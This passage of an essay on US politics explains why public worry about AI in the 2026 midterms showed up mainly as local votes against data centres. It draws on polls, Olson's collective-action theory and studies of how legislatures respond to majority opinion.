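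Concern about electricity bills seems to have roused people most. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% said higher bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Distance also mattered. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in general, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Voters' knowledge of data centres and party loyalty presumably stay the same from one question to the next, so neither can easily explain the 25-point rise in opposition.

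Supplying facts did little to soften opposition to data centres. Mills reports that people in Cygnal's focus groups learned that data centres run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some replied that those services already worked well enough and asked why more data centres were needed. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said there was also little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that passed restrictions.

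Whether any of this counts as action on AI risk is debatable. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* connects the backlash mainly to the cost of living, but also to fears that AI will take jobs and leave people with less say over their lives. Someone who votes against a building because of her electricity bill may have no view on testing AI models. In Lundry's figures, support for restrictions varied with what was being restricted. The side favouring them averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that didn't. On general rules about procedure, such as Grove City's, it averaged 51%. There were only five of these measures, in places that differ in other ways, but the pattern is discouraging for campaigners who want safety tests and incident reports, which are also rules about procedure.

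### Why the local fight was easier to join

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group often won't work for something that would benefit them all, because each member's effort makes almost no difference and each gets the benefit whether or not they help. A small group, or a few members with a great deal at stake, organises more readily.

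Sprigg Township, about as small as an electorate gets, adopted zoning with 53% of 627 ballots. The margin was fewer than 50 votes, so a resident who persuaded about 20 neighbours to switch sides could have reversed the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre would cost her $1,000 in higher bills over several years and that her campaigning raises the chance of stopping it by one percentage point. Her effort is then worth $10 to her, compared with a tenth of a cent for a voter's correct opinion in the earlier example of national AI policy.

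Even $10 wouldn't make up for several evenings of collecting signatures, but the Wilmington residents collected them anyway. Olson's argument therefore predicts where people will organise better than it explains why anyone does. It does fit the other side of the dispute, where AI companies and their investors are few, have a great deal at stake, and organised nationally and early. Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network funded by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. According to Semafor's *AI assumes larger role in US elections*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the largest donor to the midterms at the time of publication.

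People also have to believe that acting will work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving lorries to take his job, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI. It is unknown how many Americans stay quiet about AI for that reason. Research on other causes is clearer. In 2008 the psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and two colleagues combined 182 estimates of what leads people to join protests and similar collective action. A sense of injustice, a belief that the group could succeed and identification with the group each predicted taking part. The identity account of public inaction mostly treats group loyalty as a reason people dismiss a risk, but in these studies it also predicted taking part.

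Climate research shows that people can be concerned without acting. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and three co-authors pooled polls and studies from 56 countries and found that belief in climate change had only a small to moderate effect on willingness to act in climate-friendly ways. The same year Kathryn Doherty and Thomas Webler studied people already alarmed about the climate. These people were more likely to contact officials or take other public action if they thought that others were doing so and that it would make a difference. Both studies are correlational, and activists may come to believe that activism works because they do it. If the pattern carries over to AI, though, telling worried people more about the danger would do less to prompt action than showing them people like themselves getting results.

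Distrust of both parties, which the AP-NORC poll found to be common on AI, could discourage people from working through either, but it did not discourage voters who could bypass them. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves, and voters in Wilmington and Ashville overruled their local governments. The same resentment might keep people at home when they can only choose between two candidates they distrust.

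In most of the country, people worried about AI also had nothing specific to vote for or against. The United States has no national referendum. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members anxious about their careers. The moderator of the *Newsweek* webinar asked him how policymakers could help such workers, and he said there was no robust set of answers yet. He mentioned retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs, but thought the rules would be hard to enforce. Worried workers are unlikely to know what to ask Congress for if a campaign adviser can't tell them.

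Most voters also don't see AI as a near threat to their jobs. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, 47% were not at all worried that AI would take their job within two years, and 27% were fairly or very worried. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected AI to be "background music" in 2026, amplifying worries about the economy without dominating the campaign. The polls fit his forecast fairly well.

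### Agreeing about the danger, disagreeing about China

Some people may hold back because they see danger both in AI and in slowing its development. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Many, especially Trump's voters, wanted to keep the lead over China and other countries.

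Two people can agree on every fact and still come down on different sides. The probabilities here are invented.

| | Carry on at full speed | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that China takes the lead | 30% | 50% |

Suppose Maria and Tom agree that carrying on with AI development has a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance of a Chinese lead, while slowing down has a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of a Chinese lead. Both count the harm of a catastrophe as 100. If Maria counts a Chinese lead as a harm of 10, carrying on has an expected harm of 10 + 3 = 13 and slowing down 5 + 5 = 10, so she would slow down. If Tom counts it as 40, the totals are 10 + 12 = 22 and 5 + 20 = 25, so he would carry on. The two options would be equally harmful to someone who counted a Chinese lead as 25. More facts about AI would not settle their disagreement,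 because they already accept the same probabilities and differ over how bad a Chinese lead would be.

That would be a disagreement over values in which neither person is defending a group, but the poll can't show that real respondents reason this way. Some may doubt that slowing down would reduce the danger. Others may think that China would slow down too if the United States did, or that a Chinese lead would itself make a catastrophe more likely. Those are factual beliefs that information could change. Party cues may also influence respondents, since Trump opposes a slowdown partly because of China, and his voters are the ones who most want to keep the lead.

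The even split is also sensitive to wording. In the Fox News and Change Research polls, most voters preferred caution even when the question mentioned China. The Politico result helps explain why the 63% who are alarmed don't all push for a pause. It does less to explain why people who do want to slow down have still done nothing about it.

### What legislatures did with majority opinion

Legislatures are responsible for some of the inaction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% of adults thought AI guardrails were important, and nearly as many supported independent safety standards. In the Institute for Family Studies survey, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate AI. Congress has not set up a body to test AI systems before release, which the reform campaigner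 Nick Penniman was still calling for after the election.

The public has done better at blocking policies it dislikes. Republican leaders in Congress twice tried to attach a ban on state AI regulation to other bills, and the institute's polls found voters against it by about three to one. Both attempts failed, the first in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump then signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, although Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment clearly preferred rules that put safety first.

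States have gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar one.

Congress often leaves majorities this large waiting. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each change happened within four years. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43% of the time. After they controlled for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups, the average citizen's view had almost no separate effect.

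J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien disputed that last finding in 2017. They pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the questions, and that when they disagreed the rich got their way only slightly more often. Their criticism doesn't affect the 43% figure. At that rate, a popular proposal for AI safety standards would have somewhat less than an even chance of becoming law within four years, and ChatGPT was not yet four years old at the time of the midterms. The comparison is rough, because Gilens and Page studied fairly specific proposals, while "independent safety standards" could describe dozens of different bills.

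Low salience makes it easier for legislators to wait. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with law on 39 policies in the American states. Law matched the majority's view only about half the time, and more often on subjects that got more public attention. In 2026, Congress had little sign that voters were paying attention to AI. That April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. AI and data centres were chosen by 6%, and inflation and the cost of living by 93%. The exit polls suggest that the staff underestimated data centres but were right that other issues mattered far more.

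Officials moved quickly when the public loudly opposed data centres. Abbott, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, and Texas paused permits for large ones. Mamo took these shifts as a sign of growing public resistance, though he had not seen the governors' private polling. There has been no comparable public pressure for AI safety rules, and the industry's money makes such pressure harder to apply. Leading the Future's groups supported candidates of both parties, so voters who wanted to punish a pro-industry candidate may sometimes have found that the opponent was pro-industry too.
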